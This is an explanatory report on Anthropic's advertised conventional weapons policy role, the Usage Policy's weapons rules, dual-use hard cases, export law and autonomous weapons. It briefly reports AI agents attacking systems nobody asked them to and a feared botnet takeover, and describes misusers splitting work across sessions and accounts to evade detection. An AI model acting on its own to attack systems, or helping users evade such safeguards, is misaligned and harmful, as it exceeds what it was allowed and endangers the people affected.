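# Anthropic's conventional weapons policy job and the limits on using Claude with weapons

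## The job advertisement and the Gizmodo report

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write computer code and operate other software. The company sells Claude to the public, other companies and governments, and its published Usage Policy sets out what customers may do with the models. A group within Anthropic called Safeguards writes and enforces these limits. In an advertisement for a Safeguards product manager, Anthropic said the team does this work to prevent misuse of its AI services.

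In August 2026 Safeguards began looking for someone to lead its work on conventional weapons. These are weapons that are not nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological, such as pistols, missiles, bombs and armed drones. The technology news site Gizmodo reported on the advertisement on 15 September, presenting Anthropic as a company that fears for humanity's survival and is setting terms for AI in warfare. Gizmodo's article gives the wrong date for the advertisement and omits the sentences that best explain the job.

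### The post

Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) advertises a job that pays $245,000 to $285,000 a year and can be done from San Francisco, New York or Washington. The job covers "every weapon class". The advertisement mentions firearms but puts more emphasis on software: a model that operates a weapons system or writes guidance code (which steers a flying vehicle to a chosen point), and the conversion of civilian machines into weapons. The job's scope extends to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack.

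According to Anthropic, the job is hard because the components are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. Code that steadies a delivery drone in a crosswind can also steady a drone carrying a grenade. The manager has to help draw a line between forbidden weapons development and legitimate research and engineering, and then put it in a form that engineers can build into software and enforcement staff can apply.

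Anthropic lists six duties. The manager owns the conventional weapons policy and defines which activities Claude should and should not support. The manager also builds threat models, which describe who might use Claude to do harm and by what steps, and evaluations, which test how much a model could contribute to developing a weapon. The manager works with engineers to turn the policy into guardrails for the model, systems that detect forbidden requests, and enforcement tools. Difficult cases involving weapons go to the manager as the company's expert, sometimes at short notice. The manager must explain the policy and its reasoning to colleagues in product, engineering, legal and leadership. The manager also consults outside experts, governments and industry to improve the policy and its enforcement.

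Anthropic requires candidates to have applied expertise in weapons systems, from a setting such as a military service's research laboratory, a defense research agency or a weapons manufacturer. They must also know the law on weapons and weapons transfers, write precise rules, and be able to analyse a weapons system using only open sources. They need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Anthropic prefers, but does not require, knowledge of machine learning, hands-on work with arms export controls, and experience with classifiers, the programs that read requests or replies and flag or block those in a forbidden category. For the classifier experience, it wants people who can reason about precision (the share of flagged items that really belong to the category) and recall (the share of the category that gets flagged) when the target items are rare and the consequences are serious.

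Anthropic had advertised related roles earlier in the year. In March it sought a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, offering $245,000 to $280,000 and requiring a doctorate in chemistry or a related field. According to The Hans India's *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Policy Expert After Pentagon Rift Over AI Use*, some people online took that advertisement as a sign that the company was entering the weapons business, and Anthropic clarified that the role was about preventing misuse. In July Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported that the company was hiring analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The conventional weapons post extends this hiring to the weapons that cause most deaths in war. It also overlaps with the March post, since most bombs are conventional weapons that contain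 explosives, and the August advertisement does not explain how the two managers would divide that work.

### What Gizmodo reported

The Gizmodo writer AJ Dellinger came across the advertisement on Daybook, a jobs site for policy and government affairs. In *Worried About AI Ending Humanity, Anthropic Is Hiring Someone*, Dellinger (2026) quoted the phrase about defining and holding "the limits on how Claude can be used" and a longer passage on dual-use components and the range of weapons the job covers. The quotations are close to accurate.

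The inferences are more doubtful. Dellinger reasoned that if Anthropic is negotiating over where the line falls, there must be acceptable ways of using Claude to blow things up, and that this fits badly with a company that worries about existential threats. But "negotiation" is Dellinger's word. The advertisement puts "legitimate research and engineering work" on the permitted side of the line and weapons development on the other. Gizmodo left out that sentence, as well as the one that calls threat models, evaluations and detection systems "the core of this role". The second sentence came in the middle of the passage that Dellinger quoted, and the quotation doesn't mark the omission. Readers who saw both sentences would have found it harder to imagine the job as negotiating over bombs.

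Dellinger also had grounds for suspicion that did not depend on the advertisement. The article cites press reports that American forces used Claude in attacks on Iran and in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Dellinger credits Anthropic with refusing to let the Pentagon use its models in weapons that need no human intervention, which wrecked their relationship, but calls the company "much squishier" about weapons that a person still has to fire. Dellinger suggests that a company with Anthropic's fears should bar conventional weapons work altogether, and that permitting some of it protects "lucrative defense contracts". Dellinger asked Anthropic how its position on conventional weapons fits with its chief executive's call for AI safety, and had received no reply when the article appeared.

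### The essay and the order of events

The article opens by contrasting an essay with a job advertisement. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Two days later, according to Dellinger, the company advertised a job concerned with one of the most familiar ways of killing people.

The second date is wrong. According to Anthropic's job-board record, the advertisement was first published at 11:46 pm Eastern time on 21 August, 22 days before the essay. Another jobs site has a copy of the text dated 22 August. Dellinger's date comes from Daybook, where Anthropic's listing is marked "Posted September 14th 2026" and has the same description of the role. Employers can post on Daybook directly, so someone at Anthropic may well have put the listing up that day, but the text was already more than three weeks old.

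The advertisement was drafted before Amodei's essay came out, so the correction removes the suggestion that Anthropic issued a warning and then turned to weapons within two days. But the essay and the job could still conflict, whichever came first, because Anthropic still wanted to fill the post after the essay was published. Whether they do depends on what Amodei proposed.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and gave two reasons. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of that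 kind could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

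Amodei was writing about how fast models should improve, and his remarks take no position on who may use Claude for what. The advertisement is about which uses of a model to forbid. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting technical progress, and that its purpose is to give companies time to align and safeguard their models. Writing and testing limits on weapons work is part of that safeguarding, so the hire fits the essay reasonably well, unless the manager's real task is to open Claude to more military work.

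Dellinger also told readers, incorrectly, that the essay does not refer to weapons systems, autonomous or otherwise. Two days before the Gizmodo article, *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quoted Amodei's warning that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could come to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quoted the same sentence two days after the article. Falcucci's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, adds that Amodei brought up the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the Cold War negotiations over nuclear missiles.

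A narrower claim from Dellinger would have been easier to defend. When Amodei lists the risks of AI at the start of the essay, the misuses he names are cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He mentions the drones later, as something that a Chinese lead would make possible. Even so, his sentence about drones is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic regards conventional weapons as a minor matter. If AI-driven drones could decide which countries dominate others, then what Claude may contribute to a drone is a serious question, and the new manager would have to answer it.

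As of early December 2026 there was no public sign that Anthropic had filled the post, withdrawn it or rewritten the description.

### Preventing misuse or setting terms for armies

Dellinger understood the manager's job as deciding how far Claude may help armed forces use weapons. The job could equally be to stop outsiders from using Claude for weapons work that Anthropic never meant to support, whether they are hobbyists arming a drone or a hostile military unit using an ordinary account. Anthropic disclosed that September that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

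Most of the advertisement's wording suggests that the job is about preventing misuse. Anthropic wants the threat models to keep up with the technology "and its misuse", and asks for people motivated by "preventing misuse without obstructing the legitimate work in the field". It puts detection systems at the centre of the job. These are for finding what people have not declared, and a defense ministry with a contract has usually declared a good deal about its work. The remark about rare categories also suggests a focus on misuse, since requests about weapons are rare among the general public but would not be rare from an army. Anthropic lists the post under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". It asks for analysis from open sources and does not mention a security clearance, which would be an odd omission if the job involved setting terms for work on classified networks.

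Other phrases fit military use better. Armies own many weapons systems that a model could operate, while few private individuals own any. The reference to systems that "select and engage targets without human authorization" describes one of the two uses that Anthropic had excluded from its government contracts. *We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported both exclusions during the February dispute with the Pentagon, the other being mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's negotiators could hardly ignore a definition of autonomous weapons written for Claude's ordinary users. The duty to engage government and industry partners could also bring the manager into contact with military customers. The demand for a background in weapons research or manufacture is weaker evidence, because someone without that background would be poorly placed to recognise a request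 for part of a guidance system.

Selling Claude to the military is a separate job. In late October, Anthropic was still advertising for a *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)* to win business from the intelligence agencies and the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself. That job has revenue targets, while the advertisement for the conventional weapons manager mentions none. Dellinger's suspicion about money has some basis, since Anthropic plainly wants defense revenue and the head of sales is to work closely with policy staff, among others. But the two advertisements make it more likely that the weapons manager writes general rules and that other people settle the terms of military contracts, perhaps using the manager's definitions.

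Anthropic does not confirm that division of labour. The job description does not contain the words "military", "customer" or "contract", or mention the Usage Policy. Anthropic does not explain whether a licensed missile manufacturer may ask Claude for help that a hobbyist may not. The answer depends on what "the field" means in the phrase about legitimate work. A missile company has plenty of legitimate work in the field if it is weapons engineering, but may have none if it is civilian research that happens to have military uses. The manager's authority is also unclear. The manager will "own" the policy in one sentence and "help define" the line in another, and Anthropic does not state who can overrule the manager or grant an exception. Nor does it define the weapons development that it calls prohibited.

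## What counts as a conventional weapon and as developing one

Anthropic's Usage Policy contains a partial definition of weapons development, which the company rewrote about seven weeks after advertising the job. Anyone applying the rule has to decide whether the object is a weapon, and then whether the help a user wants counts as developing it.

### Conventional weapons and the problem of explosives

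The usual definition comes from a United Nations commission, which in 1948 classed atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, along with any later invention of comparable destructive effect. Conventional weapons are all the others, a varied group that includes pistols, sea mines, and lasers that blind a drone's camera. They can kill as many people as weapons of mass destruction do. In one night in March 1945, conventional American incendiary bombs killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo, probably more than the atomic bomb killed in Nagasaki.

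In a September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic counted arms, munitions and "the targeting and control systems that operate them" as conventional weapons. By that definition, a program that aims a gun is part of the weapon, even if the programmer never touches the gun. A missile can carry either a high-explosive warhead, which makes it a conventional weapon, or a nuclear one, and the software that steers it may be nearly the same in both cases.

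High explosives are hard to classify. They kill by blast and fragments, so they fall outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines chemical weapons by their toxicity. But making an explosive takes chemical knowledge, and one or two people with that knowledge can do it without a factory. In Oklahoma City in 1995, a truck bomb made from fertiliser and fuel killed 168 people. Ordinary explosives can also be part of a radiological weapon, as in a dirty bomb, which uses them to scatter radioactive material. American criminal law counts ordinary bombs and grenades as weapons of mass destruction.

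Anthropic groups high-yield explosives with unconventional weapons when it tests for the worst risks. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company works with governments and private industry to test how much its models could help someone do harm with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "and high-yield explosives". Its hiring follows the same grouping. In *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), Anthropic asks for someone who also knows how explosives work in dirty bombs. That manager builds threat models covering precursors, synthesis routes and "weaponization techniques".

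Although the conventional weapons post came later, Anthropic included "materials and energetics" among its preferred engineering backgrounds. Energetics are explosives and propellants. It would be sensible for the chemist to cover the chemistry of the filling and the weapons engineer to cover the casing, fuse and guidance, but that division is less clear for a homemade bomb.

### What the Usage Policy forbids

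Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists six prohibitions under the heading "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons". The broadest forbids using Claude to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons", explosives, dangerous materials and other systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". Another covers software and components for testing or operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Fire control means aiming a weapon and timing its shot. Users also may not arm drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms, develop systems for delivering weapons, buy, sell or transfer weapons illegally, or get around licensing and export controls.

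The remaining two prohibitions concern unconventional weapons. One forbids work on biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and on explosive devices, although the policy also lists explosives with weapons in general. The other forbids making biological or chemical agents deadlier or harder to detect. The policy does not use the word "conventional", so the new manager will be responsible for a conventional weapons policy that has no separate public text.

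Anthropic restricts particular uses of Claude, but it states that its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". The law firm Marks & Clerk makes the same point for businesses in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). A missile manufacturer may use Claude for its payroll but not to design a seeker, the part of a missile that finds the target. The prohibitions on weapons apply to every user, which largely answers a question the advertisement left open. Under the general rules, a licensed missile manufacturer gets no more help with a missile than a hobbyist does, unless Anthropic has agreed different terms with a government.

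Lawful weapons engineers have no obvious way to ask for an exception. Anthropic exempts security research authorized by a system's owner in the section on computer intrusion, and journalism and fraud checks done with consent in the section on surveillance, but it makes no exemption in the section on weapons. It also gives two examples of programs through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Others may exist, but it names none for weapons engineering.

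### How the wording changed

The earliest of these rules was a single line in Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September 2023. Under it, users could not "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", explosives or other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". The line appeared in a list of illegal or heavily regulated goods and services, between human trafficking and instructions for crime.

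By 6 June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade users to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons. The new wording added manufacture and modification but dropped "utilize", so the clause no longer plainly covered the use of a finished weapon, although other clauses forbade acts of violence and "battlefield management applications".

Anthropic announced another revision on 15 August 2025, to take effect a month later. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) summarised "some of the changes", including new rules on hacking and looser ones on political content, but did not mention weapons. The copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* shows that the weapons rule also changed, from one prohibition to four. The new prohibitions covered "weaponization and delivery processes", the evasion of regulatory controls, and, in a separate clause, high-yield explosives and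 unconventional weapons.

The 2025 revision also loosened the rule a little. It removed the words "market" and "distribute", and it prohibited acquiring a weapon only if the acquisition was illegal or evaded the controls. A gun shop that wanted Claude's help with a newspaper advertisement therefore had a better case that the rule allowed it. This wording was in force when Anthropic advertised the conventional weapons job.

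The current text dates from 8 October 2026 and took effect on 12 November. La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already banned weapons development and added more detail because people had tried to use its models for weapons control software. Whoever takes the job will probably start with a rule that others recently rewrote.

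The weapons section of Anthropic's new policy lists targeting, fire control and engagement, but not guidance. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* therefore slightly overstated things when it described the policy as explicitly covering guidance and control software. Code that steers a missile is covered only as software for operating a weapon or as part of a delivery system. That is the natural reading, and Anthropic surely intends it. But the job advertisement gave guidance code as one of its examples of the risk, so a manager hired to write "operationally precise policy" might want to add the word "guidance".

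The October revision prohibits users from "operating" weapons software as well as writing it, restoring a restriction that had been missing since 2024. It also describes the systems it covers differently. The old phrase about harm to human life was a poor fit for a machine that destroys only other machines, but the new phrase, "lethal or destructive force", fairly clearly covers one.

### From designing a weapon to reading about one

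Someone who wants a weapon might ask for help at any stage, from first sketching it to firing it. The policy is much stricter at some stages than at others.

| Kind of help | Example | Position under the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Planning the layout of a new rifle | Forbidden |
| Manufacture | Writing instructions for a machine tool that cuts rifle parts | Forbidden, even where making the rifle is legal |
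| Modification | Turning a camera drone into an armed one | Forbidden |
| Acquisition | Asking which permit a hunting rifle requires | Allowed, unless the purchase is illegal or evades controls |
| Targeting | Ranking radar sites for attack | Forbidden |
| Operation | Connecting Claude to a gun turret | Forbidden |
| General information | Explaining for a history lesson how early cruise missiles navigated | No weapons clause forbids it |

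The rule departs furthest from the law on manufacture. In much of the United States an adult may legally build a rifle at home, and gunsmiths do similar work for a living. But Anthropic put "illegally" before "acquire" and not before "produce" or "modify". Read literally, the policy forbids a licensed gunsmith from asking Claude for help with a new trigger. Anthropic may not enforce it that literally, but the text contains no exception for the gunsmith.

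Explaining how weapons work can turn gradually into helping design them, with no clear point where one becomes the other. A ban on all explanation would rule out military history, arms-control research and much journalism. Any encyclopedia could explain why missiles carry gyroscopes, but choosing a gyroscope for the user's own missile and correcting the user's code is design work. The best sign that a request is close to weapon design is probably that the user is trying to build a specific object.

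Even that sign can fail. In September Anthropic reported banning an account in China whose user had gathered public information on a microwave weapon and its suppliers and drafted briefings for senior officials. The user wrote no weapons software, but Anthropic concluded that the aim was to copy the weapon and find ways to counter it. Anthropic did not need a rule against reading about weapons to close the account, because it does not offer Claude in China.

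### What export and arms-transfer law controls

Laws on weapons transfers differ between countries, and Anthropic wants a policy "that holds up across jurisdictions". The advertisement names two sets of American rules, ITAR and EAR.

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military goods. Their core is the United States Munitions List, whose 21 categories include firearms, missiles, warships and military electronics. An exporter normally needs a license for anything on the list and for related technical data, such as blueprints. Showing the data to a foreign colleague inside the United States also counts as an export. The regulations also cover "defense services", which include helping foreigners to design, make, repair or use a listed article. Of all the law the manager must know, the rules on defense services cover the activity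 most like what an AI model does.

The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose. Even an unlisted item can require a license if the exporter knows the buyer wants it for certain missile projects. Officials call this kind of rule a catch-all control.

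Many American controls follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export policies. Its members include the United States and Russia but not China. They maintain one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods, and each government enforces the lists through its own law. The entries are often exact. For example, a civilian drone that can fly beyond its operator's sight is on the dual-use list if it can fly for at least an hour, or for at least half an hour if it can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of about 46 kilometres an hour.

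The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, regulates international trade in finished weapons. It covers eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms, and has further rules on ammunition and parts. A member state must refuse a transfer if it knows the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, it must weigh the risk of serious violations of humanitarian and human rights law. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it.

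These rules don't determine which requests an AI company should answer. They regulate transfers, mostly across borders, and someone who arms a drone in a garage in Ohio exports nothing. Both American regimes also exempt most published information, and ITAR exempts the general principles of science and engineering that universities teach. Those exemptions made sense for textbooks, which no government can recall. But a model can search thousands of published pages for the few relevant to a user's airframe, and then write the code for it. It is unclear whether the result still counts as published information, even if every fact in it was publicly available.

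The Wassenaar threshold is also hard to apply to requests for code. An export officer can find out how long a drone flies, but the same forty lines of control code may work in drones above and below the threshold.

The law and Anthropic's rules are each stricter than the other in some places. The American munitions list includes the heaviest grade of body armour, although armour delivers no force and Anthropic's prohibitions don't obviously cover it. The State Department can license an American company to sell missiles to an ally, but Anthropic's general rules still forbid the company to design them with Claude. The lists are useful to the manager mainly as an inventory of the parts and performance levels that worry governments. Catch-all controls are closer to the manager's problem because they require exporters to ask who is buying and why.

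### Dual use and the hard cases

Anthropic has not published a formula for deciding dual-use requests about weapons. A reviewer has four kinds of evidence, which often conflict: the request's technical content, the user's stated purpose, the user's identity, and the context, meaning the surrounding files, earlier sessions and account history.

A start-up asks for autopilot code that keeps a delivery drone steady and brings it, with its load, to a chosen doorstep. An attack drone needs the same functions, so a reviewer who judged only the technical content would have to refuse every drone company or none of them. The danger is real, since Anthropic found a group in Yemen adapting an open-source autopilot for weapons. The start-up's stated purpose and identity favour helping. Context is the best check on both, because a delivery business also asks about battery life, aviation permits and landing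 gently, and a weapon builder has little reason to care about a gentle landing.

Even with approval, Anthropic has further requirements if Claude itself flies the drone where people may be present and no human approves its commands. A qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, the drone must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude, and a separate controller must enforce limits such as speed and operating area.

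**Camera tracking of a moving vehicle.** Sports broadcasters use software that keeps a moving car in the frame, and a drone can use similar software to dive into the car. The content of a request again does little to settle whether it involves a weapon. That depends on what the software controls. Software that turns a camera is probably harmless, but software that steers the aircraft into whatever the camera sees may be part of a weapon. A tracking request can also be forbidden when no weapon is involved. Anthropic bans tracking "a person or their property" without consent, so Claude may help a user film a rally driver but refuse to help one follow a neighbour's car.

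The programmer may not know whether the work is for a weapon. A subcontractor can receive an order for a tracking module without being told what the finished product is, and then honestly describe the work to Claude as civilian. The biology section of Anthropic's September report gives a historical parallel in the Soviet program Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers on what was ultimately a biological weapons effort. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Other users lie about their purpose, and Anthropic observed that people who openly state a harmful one tend to be less sophisticated.

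A university team wants help making its rocket fly straight and come down by parachute. The technical content is the most worrying part of the request, because rocket guidance is close to missile guidance whatever the rocket carries. But the purpose is educational, the users are students, and the rocket has no warhead or target, so it is hard to call it a system for delivering lethal or destructive force. A filter based only on technical content might still block the request.

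Export law gives the students only limited protection. The American munitions list exempts hobby rockets, but not those with active controls such as GPS. A team that adds steering may lose the exemption even if its purpose hasn't changed, and sharing a design file with a foreign member could count as an export. A student context is also easier to fake than it looks. According to Anthropic, the group in Yemen hid what its software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed the full aim. Any one of those sessions might have passed for a student project.

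Doctors and geologists use magnetometers to measure magnetic fields, and navies use them to find submarines. Anthropic described a Russia-based user who had Claude help arrange the purchase of German-made magnetometers through a distributor in China, supposedly for civilian biomedical work. The request had almost no technical content, since asking for a price quotation is ordinary office work. But the user was a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, and had also used Claude to write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

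Refusing this request was clearly right, but the weapons section is an awkward basis for the refusal. That section forbids evading controls on acquiring weapons, but a magnetometer is not a weapon. The general ban on breaking applicable laws and the ban on using Claude from unsupported regions fit better. When Anthropic reported the case, it cited its Usage Policy and its regional rules but did not name a clause.

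Identity can be misleading, though it looks like the firmest of the four kinds of evidence because a company can at least check an address or a payment card. Anthropic reported that a user in China who was working on an anti-torpedo system posed as a manufacturer in the American defense sector. The same report describes a team of Russia-based freelancers who were building a drone swarm and had nine accounts. They used eight of these only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who judged the team by most of its accounts would have seen only civilian programmers.

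**Body armour and drone defense.** Body armour is easier to classify than drone defense. A vest only stops bullets, so a request to improve one falls outside the weapons prohibitions as written. Who is asking might still matter, since a militia wants armour for different reasons than an ambulance crew does.

Defenses against drones include microphones that detect approaching drones, jammers that cut their radio links, and interceptors that ram them. An interceptor uses destructive force, and the software that guides it to a moving target would be just as useful for attack. Sensors such as the microphones can also serve an attack. The Russian-based team's design included acoustic detection and a module for locating the people who fly opposing drones.

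The rule also covers defensive weapons. Anthropic cited its ban on weapons development when it closed the account of the user with the anti-torpedo system, even though destroying incoming torpedoes is clearly defensive. The regional violation would have been enough to close that account, so the case does not show how Anthropic would treat a permitted user. An airport in a supported country might want similar protection against drones over its runway. Its purpose, identity and context would all favour helping, but the current wording would forbid Claude from designing an interceptor for it.

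## Weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval

An interceptor guarding an airport may have only seconds to hit a drone, so its makers might let it choose targets without human approval. Anthropic's general rules forbid Claude to help design such an interceptor, whether or not a person approves each attack. In its dealings with the US government, however, Anthropic allowed a good deal of military work but refused to support fully autonomous weapons, so what Claude may do for the government depends on which weapons count as fully autonomous.

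### Degrees of autonomy

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means attacking it. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole model of tank doesn't count as a specific group, so a weapon ordered to find and destroy any tank of that model selects its own targets, even though a person chose the type of target.

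The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, adopted a position in 2021 that similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect a match to a general profile, such as the shape and heat of a vehicle. The operator may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Neither definition requires AI. A landmine fits the ICRC's wording fairly well, but the Directive excludes mines, along with cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles.

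| System | Who selects the target | Status under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software that only recommends targets | A person, from the software's suggestions | Outside the Directive unless it is part of a weapon system |
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot | Not autonomous if the pilot also controls the attack |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator, after which the weapon may home in alone | Semi-autonomous |
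| Supervised weapon that an operator can stop | The weapon | Autonomous |
| Weapon with no operator watching | The weapon | Autonomous |

Supervised weapons are the easiest to misclassify. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it is still autonomous under the Directive, because it can fire without anyone's approval. Being able to stop an attack gives the sailor less control than having to approve it, because the gun will fire even if the sailor looks away or the controls fail, while a weapon that needs approval will not.

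### What the Directive requires

The Directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off.

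Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. The Directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. For example, an American air base could field a supervised drone interceptor without this review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

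The Directive does not ban these weapons. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 text, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel working on drone defense who believed in 2021 that policy required a human to authorize each engagement, and says he was "simply wrong". In 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text does not require this. A commander may exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, and then let the weapon find its targets.

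It is still unclear how much human judgment is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity of the original 2012 policy, and the Arms Control Association noted that the new version doesn't clarify it. This wording has been central to the American position at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, since shooting down a missile over open sea calls for less deliberation than bombing a building in a city. But a company can't use the word "appropriate" to determine whether a customer's weapon leaves enough room for human judgment.

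The Directive is also internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, and required a review every year after that. As of early December, there was no public sign of the new version. A Senate committee has approved a defense bill that would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to NOTUS, the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve either.

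Other Pentagon decisions point towards more autonomy. In April the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which now envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. On 30 September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times.

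### The UN talks

International law has no specific ban either. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the members gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument about autonomous weapons. The mandate is to "develop" the instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2028 the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

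Most governments wanted more than this. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations, and about 100 supported binding rules at the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported. Supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. But a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to deploy these weapons.

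The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Until states agree on such rules, the general laws of war apply. Whatever the weapon, an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

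### Anthropic's argument from reliability

Anthropic's refusal therefore went further than American policy or any treaty. On 26 February 2026, during the contract dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei explained it in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The argument has four premises:

1. A fully autonomous weapon takes humans "out of the loop entirely" and automates both selecting and engaging targets.
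2. Frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general models, are not reliable enough today to power such a weapon.
3. Anthropic will not knowingly provide a product that puts American troops and civilians at risk.
4. Without proper oversight, these weapons cannot be trusted to show the critical judgment of trained troops, and the guardrails they need do not exist today.

Amodei concludes from these claims that Claude should not power fully autonomous weapons now. Oversight is a separate reason from reliability, because even a model that rarely makes mistakes needs someone to notice them.

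The premise about reliability is plausible, but Amodei did not say what error rate would be acceptable or which test would measure it. Soldiers misidentify targets too, so a model could be unreliable and still do better than the people it replaced. The model would also have to perform well against enemies who try to fool it with decoys and jamming, and good results on ordinary tasks are weak evidence that it would. The third premise is oddly narrow because, read literally, it covers only American civilians, while civilians in the country under attack are the most likely to die from a targeting mistake.

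Anthropic's February refusal was based on current conditions, not pacifism. In his statement, Amodei used the word "today" about both reliability and guardrails, and conceded that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon with research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. If that research succeeded and somebody built the guardrails, Anthropic could supply Claude for such a weapon without contradicting the statement.

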